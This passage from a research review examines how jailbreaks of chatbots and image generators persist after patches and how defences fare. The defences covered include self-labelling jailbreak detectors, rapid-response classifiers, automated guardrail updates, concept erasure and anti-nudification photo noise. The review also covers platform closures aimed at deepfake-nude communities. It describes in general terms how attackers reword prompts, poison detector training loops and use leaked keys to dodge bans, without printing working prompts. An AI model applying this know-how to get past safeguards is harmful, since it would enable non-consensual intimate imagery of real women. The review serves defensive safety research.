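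Users reacted to updates in part by writing longer jailbreaks. Shared jailbreaks were about one and a half times as long as ordinary prompts, and their length peaked in June, September and November 2023, the months when OpenAI released new versions. The extra length may not have helped, since Shen and colleagues found no significant link between length and success. This supports Creo and colleagues' view that users were not becoming much more skilful. That is only partly reassuring, because users needed persistence rather than skill to revive an old jailbreak.

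### Newer chatbots

Shared jailbreaks seem to have worked much less often on the chatbots of 2025. In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) collected 198 of them between January and May 2025, 43 percent from Discord. They altered each in 71 ways and tried the resulting prompts on nine commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Between 0.6 and 4.1 percent of the attempts succeeded, depending on the model.

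Those rates can't be compared directly with the 68.5 percent from 2023, because many of the 71 alterations probably ruined the prompt and almost half of the answers were neither a clear refusal nor a clear success. Even with a low average rate, a group could find many prompts that work. Applying 71 alterations to 198 prompts gives 14,058 combinations, so the lowest rate would mean about 84 successes and the highest about 576.

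Gasmi and colleagues write that new jailbreak variants often appear within days of a patch, but they take this claim from earlier literature and did not measure it themselves. If it is right, it would largely settle whether jailbreakers or the people patching against them are faster. Their system can retest each jailbreak after 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, which would show how long each one lasts, but the published results come from a single round of tests.

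How long a jailbreak lasts depends on whether one counts the exact text, which may stop working in a day, or the general approach, which can work for years. In *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), testers who used an approach known since early 2023 succeeded in 31.8 percent of conversations, excluding one unusually easy task. The approach belongs to the oldest large family in Shen and colleagues' collection, whose original texts OpenAI had largely disabled two years earlier.

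Larger collections have not filled the gap. *SoK* (2025) combines 445,752 text jailbreaks from 48 sources, many times more than Shen and colleagues had, but its published fields do not include a date. Researchers can use it to test a new safeguard against old attacks, but not to measure how quickly people replaced those attacks.

### What carries over to pictures

The habits of the people involved probably carry over best to image generators, since groups that jailbreak them show the same copying and some of the same wish for secrecy. The success rates carry over much less well, because a company that runs an image generator can check the finished picture.

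In 2023, checking a model's answers did little to stop jailbreaks. When Shen and colleagues ran GPT-3.5's answers through OpenAI's moderation tool, the average success rate of the jailbreaks fell by 9.1 percentage points, from 68.5 percent, but the tool cut the success rate of the most effective prompt by 43.1 points. Two other safeguards, which examined the question or both the question and the answer, lowered the average by 3 points or less.

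By comparison, OpenAI's image check caught 87 percent of the forbidden images that its generator produced in ordinary mode in the 2026 tests. Three years of progress and a different kind of test explain part of the difference. Nudity in a picture is also easier to detect than harmful advice in text, because advice can be worded to look harmless, while a naked body is usually recognisable however the user phrased the request. Rewording a request for explicit nudity should therefore help less than rewording did with GPT-3.5.

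That advantage shrinks for images like Grok's swimwear pictures, which may not show whether the person is real. Users can also settle for a slightly milder picture than the one a patch blocks.

The files that people use to make NCII at home are even harder to control, because copies survive deletion. Cui and colleagues studied sexual add-on models that 4chan users had shared through an online archive. The original hosts had deleted 63 percent of these models at least once, and all of the deleted ones were still available for download.

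## Experiments on safeguards that are updated

Many of the jailbreaks that OpenAI's November 2023 update blocked had spread months earlier. Several research teams have since built safeguards that learn from new jailbreaks within days or weeks. Most of these experiments concern text chatbots, and researchers have usually tested image generators' safeguards at only one point in time.

### A detector that goes out of date

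Piet and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. The harmless queries came from a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The researchers took about 900 of the jailbreaks from Shen and colleagues' data, after checking the labels by hand, and simulated the other 3,000.

For each day, the researchers drew ten prompts from the 76 on the website where users voted on jailbreaks. About half of the draws imitated novices, who choose whatever is popular. If prompt i had v_i more votes for than against, a novice chose it with probability v_i / Σv_j, where the sum covers all prompts with a positive balance. The other draws imitated experienced users, who follow trends, so the researchers replaced v_i with the rate at which prompt i was gaining votes. They then attached a different harmful question to each prompt, so that a detector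 could not succeed by memorising the questions.

The 3,000 examples came from only 76 texts, so each text appears about 39 times on average. Once a detector has learned one of them, the same wording recurs with new questions. Members of exploit groups alter their prompts, so a real company would probably find them harder to detect.

The detector was a small language model trained to separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts. When the researchers trained it on the first month's data and never updated it, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 percent to 5.5 percent over nine months. A company could not go long without updating such a detector, but its performance declined gradually.

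### How a detector can train on its own labels

A company could pay people to label every new prompt and retrain the detector each week, but that would be far too expensive for a popular chatbot. Piet and colleagues tried a cheaper method, called self-labelling:

1. People label the prompts from the first month, and the company trains a detector on them.
2. During the next week, the detector sorts incoming prompts into jailbreaks and harmless requests.
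3. The company treats those verdicts as correct and adds the prompts to the training data.
4. It retrains the detector on everything collected so far, uses the new version for a week and repeats the process.

The researchers allowed the detector to block one harmless request in a thousand. At that setting, retraining it every week on its own labels cut the share of jailbreaks it missed over the whole period from about 4 percent to 0.3 percent. Retraining it every week on human labels did no better.

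A detector can improve by training on its own answers because jailbreaks change in small steps. If a new jailbreak shares most of its features with an old one, the detector will usually recognise it. Retraining then teaches the detector the new features, which helps it recognise the next variant. By December it can catch a prompt that it would not have recognised in March, provided that it was trained on enough of the variants in between.

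The first detector therefore has to label the early variants correctly. When people labelled only one week of prompts, self-labelling was much less effective, and less frequent retraining made it nearly useless.

| Prompts labelled by people at the start | Later retraining | Harmless requests blocked | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | None | 0.1% | 4.2% |
| One month | Weekly, own labels | 0.1% | 0.3% |
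| One month | Weekly, human labels | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| One week | None | 0.3% | 4.5% |
| One week | Weekly, own labels | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| One week | Monthly, own labels | 0.3% | 4.4% |
| One week | Weekly, human labels | 0.3% | 0.2% |

At a looser setting, which blocked 1 percent of harmless requests, self-labelling made the detector that started from one week of labels slightly worse, because it was learning from its own mistakes as though they were correct. It missed 2.5 percent of jailbreaks, compared with 2.0 percent when the researchers did not update it.

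The researchers also tried to save computing power by retraining only on the half of the data the detector was least certain about. That raised misses from 0.2 to 2.2 percent, again slightly worse than no retraining. A detector is most likely to mislabel the cases it is uncertain about, and without the easy cases there is less to correct the errors.

### A monitor for unfamiliar jailbreaks

Self-labelling fails when a jailbreak is completely new, because the detector labels it harmless and the next round of training reinforces the mistake. Piet and colleagues therefore built a separate monitor that examines what a prompt does instead of how it is worded.

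The monitor first checks whether the chatbot gave a harmful answer. If so, a language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the question attached to it. The monitor then combines the suspected jailbreak with ten other forbidden questions, each about a different kind of harm. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the monitor classifies the prompt as a jailbreak.

The monitor caught 95.9 percent of jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer, with false alarms on 1 percent of harmless prompts. The self-labelling detector did better on the same data. But the monitor was much better at catching two kinds of machine-generated jailbreak that were absent from the training data. It caught 51 percent of the successful attacks of one kind and 79 percent of the other, while the detector caught 10 and 14 percent.

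A false alarm rate of 1 percent is too high for automatic blocking on a busy service. The researchers suggest using the monitor to flag possible new jailbreaks for human analysts, who could add the real ones to the detector's training data.

This monitor recognises jailbreaks that work for many kinds of harm, but Piet and colleagues found that it missed those that work for only one, which is the kind that suits a group devoted to NCII. An image company would therefore have to change the test, for example by trying the suspected jailbreak on requests for several invented people.

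### What happens if attackers react

Piet and colleagues assume that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't design their jailbreaks to get past it. The people who wrote the prompts in 2023 were reacting to ChatGPT's refusals, and the researchers built their detector afterwards. The 0.3 percent therefore measures how well the detector keeps up with jailbreaks that change for reasons other than the detector itself.

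An exploit group would react. Its members might try 50 wordings and share the one that gets through, which is one the detector has labelled harmless. When hundreds of members copy it, self-labelling adds hundreds of mislabelled examples to the training data, and the next version of the detector may accept the jailbreak even more readily. To break this loop, a company would need another source of labels, such as human reviewers, the separate monitor or a check on the finished output.

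*DARWIN* (July 2026) comes closer to testing this situation. Researchers continually trained a text guardrail, a separate model that screens requests or answers, on jailbreaks from an attacking program that also kept evolving. The guardrail recognised an average of 95.0 percent of unsafe material across nine benchmarks. This is encouraging, but the attacker was software whose jailbreaks went straight into the guardrail's training, and members of a private group do not hand over theirs.

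### Learning a whole family from one example

Earlier work had shown that a company may not need hundreds of examples of a jailbreak to block it. Peng, Michael and colleagues proposed in *Rapid Response* (2024) that companies watch for new jailbreaks and quickly block whole families of them, because no fixed safeguard had proved unbreakable.

The researchers tested six families of text jailbreaks on three language models that are now old, including GPT-4o. The defender saw as few as one successful example from each family. Another language model then wrote about 1,000 imitations of each example, applied to different harmful requests, and the researchers trained a classifier on these imitations and a set of harmless queries. The attack success rate fell more than 240-fold for new jailbreaks that used the same strategies.

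The researchers had also prepared variants of each strategy that the defender had not seen. Success rates for those variants fell by about 94 percent. This is a much better result than OpenAI's November 2023 update achieved against reworded prompts, though the models, jailbreaks and tests were different.

Adding 1,000 imitations per family reduced the average success rate of attacks on the best defence from 12 percent to about 1.3 percent, counting familiar and unseen variants together.

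Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text patterns to block, a more elaborate version of a list of banned terms. After one example, the patterns cut attacks of the same type more than 15-fold, but they worked considerably less well on unseen variants.

This experiment also used variants that were fixed in advance. Nobody studied the new classifier and designed a jailbreak to beat it, and the researchers warn that attackers who know how the method works may find ways to exploit it. They also assume that the company can recognise a harmful answer after sending it, and so get the first example to learn from, but they did not measure how long that recognition takes.

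Their last condition is that a single failure should do little damage, so that the company can close the gap before serious harm builds up. NCII doesn't fit this condition well, since one convincing fake nude can harm the woman in it. A fast patch can still protect the women other members would have targeted later.

### Updates in a working product

Attackers can react to a safeguard that a company runs for real customers. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for one such safeguard, a text guardrail made by the Chinese security company Sangfor. Between April and June 2026, Sangfor needed to update it for 15 new threats, which included both jailbreaks and harmful subjects that the guardrail had never learned. An automated system closed 14 of them.

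Each update starts when Sangfor's staff confirm a threat and collect at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. Language models then write roughly 4,000 training examples in about five hours, half harmful and half harmless. Many of the harmless ones closely resemble the harmful ones, so that the guardrail learns to tell them apart instead of blocking the whole subject.

The system next takes about three hours to check the examples and choose which to keep. It runs the current guardrail on each one eight times and keeps every example with a wrong or uncertain result, plus a smaller number of easy ones. Training takes another six hours, for a total of 16 hours. Two of the six updates that the paper describes in detail needed eight more hours of training. Sangfor's staff used to spend 40 to 90 hours on the same work.

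The new version of the guardrail goes into use only if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one. The score falls both when the guardrail misses a threat and when it blocks something harmless. On requests for help with gambling, an update raised the share of threats caught from 43 to 99 percent and cut the share of harmless requests blocked from 18 to 1.5 percent. Better training can reduce both kinds of error at once, at least when the old guardrail handled the subject badly.

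Those 16 to 24 hours begin when staff confirm a threat. They exclude the time taken to notice it and apparently also the final review before release. Sangfor learned of some threats from customer complaints. The system shortens the part of the window of exposure that follows discovery, but a jailbreak that nobody reports could still work for months.

The one failure was against an attack in a language that the models writing the training data did not know well. An automated update is limited by the quality of the examples it learns from. Staff took over after two automated attempts failed.

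*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guardrail that looks for prompts unlike its training data and updates itself on them, without waiting for anyone to confirm that they are dangerous. When Ming and colleagues tested the guardrail, it adapted well to unusual jailbreaks but never reacted to two kinds of misinformation request, because these looked like ordinary text, as requests for NCII also can.

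*GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes another system, which looks for new jailbreaks outside the company. Every week or month, it searches newly published datasets and research papers and adds what it finds to its own records. It prioritises popular datasets, which would help against jailbreaks that many people already know. But a prompt that a private Telegram group shares will not appear in a published dataset within days, and may never appear in one.

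### Checking the words and checking the picture

Image companies have an advantage in finding new jailbreaks, because a forbidden picture can reveal a jailbreak however the user worded the prompt. In OpenAI's tests of Images 2.0, both kinds of check caught most of the forbidden pictures, and the check on the picture caught more. A company could also use blocked pictures to label the prompts that produced them, which would correct some of the errors that a self-labelling detector makes. Researchers have not published a test of such a system on an image generator over time.

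The simpler filters that come with open-weight generators do far worse. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026) tests five such generators on harmful content that viewers can recognise only if they know a particular culture, and on a comparison set that doesn't require such knowledge. On the comparison set, the prompt filter stopped 8 percent of requests, the picture filters stopped between 3 and 9 percent, and both kinds together stopped between 9 and 16 percent, depending on the generator. On the culture-specific content, both kinds together stopped an average of less than 4 percent.

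These figures don't contradict OpenAI's, because they cover different content and much weaker filters. They show that checks on finished images vary widely in what they can detect. A filter has to recognise what makes an image harmful, so checking the finished image helps little if the filter detects only a few obvious signs.

Checkers also differ in what they flag as unsafe. *No Safe Dose* (2026) compared four of them on the same 7.94 million training pictures, and the share flagged ranged from 1.2 percent to 12.8 percent. These are not false positive rates, because nobody knows how many of the pictures were unsafe. But a company that switched from one checker to another could block ten times as many images.

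Nudity detectors also raise false alarms. *VisualErase* (2026) reports that NudeNet, a detector many researchers use, frequently flagged pictures that were censored or not explicit. This affects research as well as products, because a safeguard tested with such a detector may look worse than it is.

In a post on Google's developer forum, *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, a user from the lingerie and sleepwear trade complained that Google's image generator had suddenly started rejecting ordinary product pictures. This is one complaint, and the user could only guess at the cause. But lingerie shops need pictures that resemble the images that a patch against undressing people is meant to block.

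### Removing a concept from the model

A company can also try to make the model itself unable to draw nudity. Researchers call this concept erasure. They change the model's weights so that a request for the concept produces something else, such as a clothed person, while the model's other abilities stay the same.

The best methods work fairly well on ordinary requests. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared nine built-in defences, including several kinds of concept erasure, on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open-weight model from 2022. They generated two pictures for each prompt and counted a failure if either was forbidden. The model failed on 97.6 percent of the prompts for explicit pornography when unprotected, and on 19.0 percent with the second-best defence.

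The maker's original choices can matter as much as a defence added later. PixArt, another open-weight model in the same study, failed on 20.8 percent of those prompts without any added defence. Zhang and colleagues also found that the defences had trouble with several kinds of forbidden content at once, so a method that works for nudity may do little to stop violence or political fakes.

Removing unsafe pictures from the training data only partly prevents a model from producing unsafe images. For *No Safe Dose*, researchers removed every picture that one checker flagged. A model trained on the remaining data still produced unsafe images for about 16 percent of prompts, compared with about 20 percent for the unfiltered data and 25 percent when the researchers raised the unsafe share of the data to 9.6 percent. Some unsafe pictures probably remained in the filtered data, because other checkers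 flagged many that the first had passed.

Erasure works less well when someone tries to defeat it. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that most methods removed nudity well on ordinary prompts but did significantly worse under attack. In a related test with a harmless object, one older method made the object harder to request but did not remove it from the model. The object reappeared in 16 percent of ordinary attempts and in 30 to 68 percent of attempts under three kinds of attack.

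*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that some of the most robust erasure methods substantially worsen unrelated pictures and need a great deal of computing power, while edits to the weights that need less computing power are often unreliable under attack. The paper proposes a method intended to combine the advantages of both. For a hosted generator, the damage to unrelated pictures may be the larger obstacle, since every customer would see it.

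Concept erasure also offers little lasting protection for open-weight models, because users can retrain their copies on a few pictures to restore what the maker removed. *TEA* (2026) tests robustness to attacks through the model's inputs, but not to retraining.

Researchers can erase a particular person, as well as a subject, from a model. *VisualErase* includes experiments on erasing Taylor Swift's likeness, which would have been a useful patch for Designer in 2024. The approach is much less practical for private people, because a company would have to know whom to protect and repeat the process for each of them. A user can also upload a photograph of someone the model has never learned to draw.

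### Protecting the photograph

Some researchers have tried to protect people without relying on the companies. Before posting a photograph, its owner adds noise too faint to see, which is meant to make an image model fail when editing the picture. Earlier studies reported good results, but they tested harmless edits, such as a new background.

*BODYBENCH* (Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these methods against nudification. The researchers generated 648 pictures of clothed adults who do not exist, to avoid making fake nudes of real people. They protected the pictures, tried to undress the people in them with an open-weight editing model, and measured nudity in the results. Scores run from 0, for a fully sexualised result, to 1, when the protection prevented any sign of nudity.

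In the easiest test, the defender knew exactly which part of the picture the attacker would edit. AdvPaint scored 0.951, while unprotected pictures scored 0.489 because the editing model often failed even without interference. Two of the other three methods scored lower than the unprotected pictures, and the remaining one scored higher but left visible noise on the photograph.

A real defender cannot know the exact edit in advance. As the attacker's edit moved further from the one the defender had planned for, AdvPaint's score fell to 0.739, then 0.457 and finally 0.283. Ordinary editing software introduces differences of this kind, so an attacker could weaken the protection without knowing it was there. AdvPaint was still useful at the smallest mismatch, since unprotected pictures scored only 0.146 for the same edit, but none of the methods remained effective at the larger mismatches.

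The study also explains why earlier results looked better. Researchers had usually measured how much the protection changed the edited picture, pixel by pixel. Two common measures of this kind had almost no correlation with protection against nudity (−0.16 and −0.18). The noise could change the background and colours considerably and still leave a recognisable nude.

Qiwei and colleagues used NudeNet as one of their two measures of nudity, so false alarms may have lowered the scores somewhat. That could not explain AdvPaint's steep fall, because they used the same detector in every test. A more important limit is that they attacked with only one editing model, an old one that the inventors of these methods had designed the protection against. How the noise would affect Grok or another hosted generator is unknown.

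With these methods, the owner also cannot update a photograph after other people have copied it, whereas a company can update a safeguard on its own server. The noise has to work against every later editing model, because an attacker can keep the picture until one appears that the noise doesn't disrupt.

### Tests of current generators

By 2026 the large companies had access to several of these techniques, but outsiders could still get past their safeguards. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report*, from January, gives a worst-case safe rate under attack of 54 percent for Google's Nano Banana Pro and 19.67 percent for Seedream 4.5, from the Chinese company ByteDance. A count of refusals would have wrongly ranked Seedream as the safer of the two, because it refused more requests but produced more harmful pictures when its filters failed.

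In tests later that year, the security company White Circle still got forbidden nude images from current OpenAI and Google generators. EURweb's *OpenAI, Google AI Image Tools Fail Nudity Safety Tests* reports that the newest models did worse than their predecessors.

OpenAI's own tests had found no significant difference between Images 2.5 and Images 2.0. Both results can be right, because a company's fixed set of prompts may miss weaknesses that an outsider finds by looking for them. According to Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*, White Circle suspects that more capable models are also better at following unusual instructions, or that developers put more effort into abilities than into safeguards. It has not proved either explanation. Whatever the reason, a company that replaces its model may lose some of the protection it built up by patching the old one.

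*ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, a BBC report reprinted by MyJoyOnline, describes a similar case in which OpenAI added safeguards against a jailbreak that Mindgard had found, but small changes were enough to get forbidden images again. Mindgard had alerted OpenAI in May and received only an automated reply, and OpenAI took further action after the BBC contacted it. Peng and colleagues designed their method for companies that have one example of a jailbreak and need to block similar ones. OpenAI described its change only as additional safeguards, so outsiders cannot tell whether it tried a similar method.

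In July, Axios reported that one Mindgard jailbreak had worked on both ChatGPT and Grok. Axios's attempts on Grok failed repeatedly, although Mindgard said that persistent attempts could eventually succeed. When a jailbreak works on two companies' products and only one company patches it, people can keep using it on the other's product. A company can also learn from a jailbreak first used on a competitor's product, if the competitor or the finder shares it.

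## What happened when groups, services and users were removed

A company can patch its own image generator, but it has no control over the chats where people trade jailbreaks or the sites where they post the results. Telegram, web hosts, courts and police have some control over these. Since 2018 they have closed groups, forums and bots, and a few people have faced lawsuits or arrest. Researchers can compare activity before and after each case, though they cannot rule out other causes for any change.

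A closure reduces abuse only if it ends more activity than reappears elsewhere. If a group with 1,000 active members closes and 200 of them regroup, 800 have gone, even though the group appears to be back. Reporters usually notice the reopening, but few people have counted the members who did not return. Most of these measures targeted NCII in general rather than jailbreaks, so their results are indirect evidence about exploit groups.

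### Telegram groups that reopened within hours

AI Forensics watched 16 Italian and Spanish groups and channels for six weeks, during which Telegram closed several of them. They reopened under the same names a few hours later. The researchers did not say how many closures there were or how many members came back, but The Straits Times' *Researchers unmask trade in nude images on Telegram* reports that all the groups were active when the researchers wrote up their findings. Some administrators ran public and private versions of the same group, which would have made a quick return easier.

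Telegram replied that its terms forbid sharing NCII, including deepfakes. It also said its moderation prevents the mass distribution of harmful content better than moderation on the "very large online platforms", the services that face the strictest EU rules.

Telegram blocked 44,085,169 groups and channels in 2025, according to Hüseynzadə (2026) in *Telegram blocked over 44 million groups and channels in 2025*. That is almost three times the 15.4 million reported in National Daily's *Telegram blocks 15.4m groups in 2024 amid content moderation scrutiny*. Telegram's safety page lists another 30.9 million so far in 2026.

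These totals provide very little information about NCII because Telegram does not publish a figure for intimate images of adults. It attributes 952,318 of the 2025 closures to child sexual abuse material and 236,573 to terrorism, which together make up 2.7 percent. Closures for intimate images of adults must be among the other 97.3 percent, along with closures for whatever else Telegram forbids.

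The number of groups Telegram closes also rises when members regroup after a closure. If an administrator reopens a group ten times and Telegram closes it each time, the total grows by ten while the same people keep talking. To show that its moderation works, Telegram would need to publish how long groups last before it closes them and how many of their members join a replacement.

### A policy change and the lifespan of channels

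Marjanov and colleagues measured how long Telegram channels last, but they studied channels that sell stolen data such as card numbers and passwords. Sellers on those channels want steady income and their customers pay for subscriptions, so they may react to closures differently from men who swap fake nudes for free.

The average channel was active for 35 weeks. The shortest-lived tenth lasted less than a month and the longest-lived tenth about a year and a half. By the end of the study, 1,006 of the 1,282 channels that sold or shared data had gone inactive. The researchers had membership counts for 783 of these, and three quarters had their highest recorded membership in the week before they disappeared. Channels that people were abandoning would have shrunk first, so Telegram probably banned most of the inactive channels while they were still growing.

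The researchers used a Cox model to estimate how different characteristics changed a channel's risk of ending in a given week. The model sets the risk for a channel of age t at h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …), where h₀(t) is the baseline risk at that age. Each x is a characteristic, such as whether another channel advertises the channel, and each β measures how much that characteristic raises or lowers the risk.

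The strongest predictor was Telegram's policy. The risk rose after the company's September 2024 announcement about cooperating with law enforcement, and again around January 2025. Membership growth also fell that month, and people kept leaving in the following weeks. 404 Media's *Telegram Gave Authorities Data on More than 20,000 Users* reports that Telegram gave authorities data on 22,777 users in the first three months of 2025, compared with 5,826 in the same months of 2024.

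The measured effect may be somewhat too large. The researchers started collecting data in August 2024, so they missed channels that had already died, which makes channel deaths in the earlier period look rarer than they were. The result held when they used only channels they had observed from the start, although that left just a few weeks of data before the announcement.

When a seller's channel was banned, "gateway" channels, which advertised other channels, helped customers find the replacement. Advertised channels gained an average of 25 members a day, compared with nine for the others. The gap was smaller when the researchers averaged growth over each channel's whole life, at ten members a day compared with four.

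The researchers also followed one seller through two bans. The main channel had more than 2,000 members in January 2025, and the owner created a backup in February. When Telegram banned the main channel in June, people moved to the backup, which took over the old name. Telegram banned the backup a month later, when it had just under 700 members, a fifth of the first channel's peak. The researchers could not find a third channel. The seller had lost most of his audience and then disappeared from view, although in late June the first ban would have looked like a failure. This is a single case, and customers who paid for a subscription may have had other reasons not to follow.

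Nobody has measured this for groups that share NCII. If their members behave at all like these customers, the reopened Italian and Spanish groups may have come back smaller. A free group would probably recover more of its members than a paid channel, because rejoining is free.

### Bots with a replacement ready

Telegram removed 75 nudifying bots and related channels in 2024 after the magazine WIRED asked about them, but new bots soon appeared. According to Candid.Technology, WIRED had counted more than 4 million monthly users across the bots and found 25 channels that promoted them.

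When Jarvis reviewed such bots in June 2026, many had serial numbers in their names, apparently because each had replaced one that Telegram had removed. The bots told users to save the address of a permanent website, which would direct them to the current bot if the old one stopped working. Britain had blocked many of these websites, but the bots still worked there. In every case Jarvis tested, a British user could also reach the blocked site through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country.

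The operator of a bot like this loses little when Telegram removes it, because the program behind it, the customers' balances and the image model can all be kept elsewhere. Jarvis recommends that investigators link each bot to its website, payment route and advertisers and report them all together. That seems sensible, though he does not describe anyone trying it.

Customers can lose more than operators do. In a Reddit thread from October 2025 that Medeiros and colleagues reproduce, users complained that a Telegram bot had vanished along with the credits they had paid for. Another user immediately posted a link to a rival that would earn him a reward. The removal had sent those customers to a competitor, but people who lose money several times may hesitate to pay again.

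### Two closures of the same community

The best-known case in this field of users moving to a new site after a ban followed Reddit's removal of its original deepfake forum in February 2018. A replacement site, MrDeepfakes, launched a week later, according to Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*. Ding and colleagues describe MrDeepfakes as both a place to watch fake videos and a forum where video makers helped one another. The developers of a popular face-swapping program linked to it for technical support.

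It is unclear how much of the Reddit community moved to MrDeepfakes. An earlier study found that 1,880 people had posted pictures or videos there. This is a tiny fraction of the Reddit forum's subscribers, but most subscribers of any forum never post. The ban still did not stop the makers, who ended up on a site whose owners wanted them.

MrDeepfakes closed on 5 May 2025, announcing that a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn its service. On 28 April, the House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, a federal law against publishing NCII, which the president had already promised to sign. This time researchers could measure what happened on other sites. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated the closure and the vote as one shock because they were too close together to separate.

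The researchers collected weekly counts from November 2024 to September 2025 on 4chan and two other large sites, which they call Website A and Website B. For each site, they built a "synthetic control", an estimate of what would have happened without the shock, from sections of that site devoted to other kinds of pornography. A simple comparison of spring and summer would have been misleading because activity on these sites changes all the time.

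Y₁ₜ is the number of posts in the deepfake section in week t, and Yⱼₜ is the number in another section j. The method uses nonnegative weights wⱼ that add up to 1 and make Σ wⱼYⱼₜ follow Y₁ₜ as closely as possible before the shock. After the shock, the estimated effect in week t is Y₁ₜ − Σ wⱼYⱼₜ.

To check whether the difference could be due to chance, the researchers repeated the calculation for each of the other sections as if it had received the shock. They then ranked all the sections by how far each departed from its own synthetic control. If the deepfake section ranks first of 27, the p-value is 1/27, or 0.037.

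| Section | Measure | Average weekly difference from the estimate | Rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |
| Website A, AI and other fakes | Posts | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, AI and other fakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
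| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |

No section shows a statistically significant fall, and several grew much faster than expected. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure mainly moved activity around, and that the law's passage caused some of the increases. The first conclusion is plausible, but the data are not enough to support the second.

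On Website A, the numbers began to rise above the estimate in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote. The researchers suggest that users anticipated the law or were reacting to a British deadline for websites to assess their risks. A simpler explanation is that AI tools were improving. Better tools would increase posts in the deepfake section but leave ordinary pornography much as it was, and the method would record that difference as an effect of the shock.

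The 4chan result has a different problem because the whole site was offline from 14 to 25 April, and the House voted three days after it came back. People who had been waiting may have posted their requests all at once, but that would hardly explain an increase that lasted until September. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the board, 86 percent asked for synthetic sexual images, mostly of private people such as girlfriends and classmates. MrDeepfakes was devoted to celebrities, so its former users probably didn't make most of those requests.

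Website B's "AI-generated" label covers any pornography made with AI, including pictures of people who do not exist. The two labels closest to what MrDeepfakes offered, "fakes" and "celebrities", did not change significantly. The researchers acknowledge that users may have started avoiding those labels.

The increases also seem too large to be explained by simple displacement. According to the earlier study, users made 48,734 posts on MrDeepfakes in about seven years, or roughly 130 a week. The increase on Website A alone was more than five times that. Even if every regular poster had moved there and kept posting at the same rate, most of the growth would have come from somewhere else.

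The study is therefore good evidence that a new federal law and the loss of a famous site did not visibly shrink the trade in the next five months. It is weaker evidence about where MrDeepfakes users went, because the researchers did not follow any of them. They also counted posts, not views, so they could not tell whether a large number of people who only watched had stopped. Unlike the Telegram groups, MrDeepfakes had not come back a year later.

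An Italian forum with more than 700,000 registered users also shut down in August 2025 after a public outcry. That winter, AI Forensics found former users on Telegram asking whether it had reopened or whether anyone knew of a similar site. These users had migrated, as the researchers say, but those still asking had evidently not found a full replacement.

### Civitai and the models of real people

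Civitai, a website where people share open-weight image models and LoRAs, tightened its rules in spring 2025 under pressure from payment companies and ahead of the new American law. It removed models that imitated real people, and users then uploaded thousands of them elsewhere.

Medeiros and colleagues looked for the effect on 4chan. Mentions of models, LoRAs and other resources rose briefly in July and August 2025, about two months after the ban, and then fell back. The researchers call this possible displacement. They can't confirm it because their data begin on 9 June, after the ban, so there are no earlier months for comparison. The delay also means the rise could have had another cause, such as a new model that people wanted to discuss.

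Users' comments are more informative than the counts. In July, one said that the community had been forced to make its own celebrity LoRAs since Civitai banned them, and complained of finding none for two particular women. Another said that one of the best makers, because he was American, now shared files only by torrent, which passes them directly between users' computers. Both comments describe displacement but also some loss, because files became harder to find and some had no replacement yet.

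The ban probably mattered less to the most skilled users, who could train a new LoRA themselves, than to people who only knew how to download one from a well-organised public website.

A change to one nudifying app's rewards had a clearer effect. Until October 2025, promoters on six Reddit forums mentioned this app most, because it rewarded them with free credits. Then its owners gave themselves the right to cancel rewards and remove credits. Mentions of the app fell sharply, and most of those that remained were complaints about lost credits. Some promoters switched to other apps, so total mentions fell less than mentions of this one. The owners presumably acted to save money, not to protect women, but this suggests that much of the advertising depended on small rewards that someone could stop.

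### Lawsuits and arrests

Microsoft filed suit in Virginia in December 2024 against a network it calls Storm-2139, over misuse of its image generator. In February 2025 it named four alleged developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft says members used customers' access keys that had leaked online to get into its hosted AI services. It says they then altered what the services would do and sold access to others, with instructions for making forbidden images, including non-consensual intimate images of celebrities.

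This was close to an exploit group run as a business. The leaked keys also let it get around account bans, because any account Microsoft closed belonged to an innocent customer.

A court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that was central to the operation. According to the company, members then speculated in their chats about who would be identified, some wrote to its lawyers to blame one another, and others posted the lawyers' personal details. The reaction suggests that the suit damaged trust inside the network, which a patch could not have done. But Microsoft did not publish the number of forbidden images or users before and after the seizure, so how much abuse the suit prevented and how many customers found another seller are unknown.

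xAI's suit in July 2026 was against a single Grok user. A company that runs a hosted generator can be in a good position to bring such a case, because its records may connect an account to the requests and the pictures. There is no evidence yet on whether the suit changed what other users did, and one case among so many offenders may not worry them much.

Police have mostly pursued people who made or shared images of someone they knew, and the administrators of large groups. According to Jarvis, fake nudes shared on Telegram in South Korea in 2024 affected more than 500 schools and universities. Most of the people police arrested were teenagers. A youth court in Extremadura, Spain, convicted 15 minors over AI-made nudes of schoolgirls and ordered probation and education. Italian prosecutors have charged channel administrators. These cases may have stopped the people involved, but nobody has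 measured whether they deterred others.

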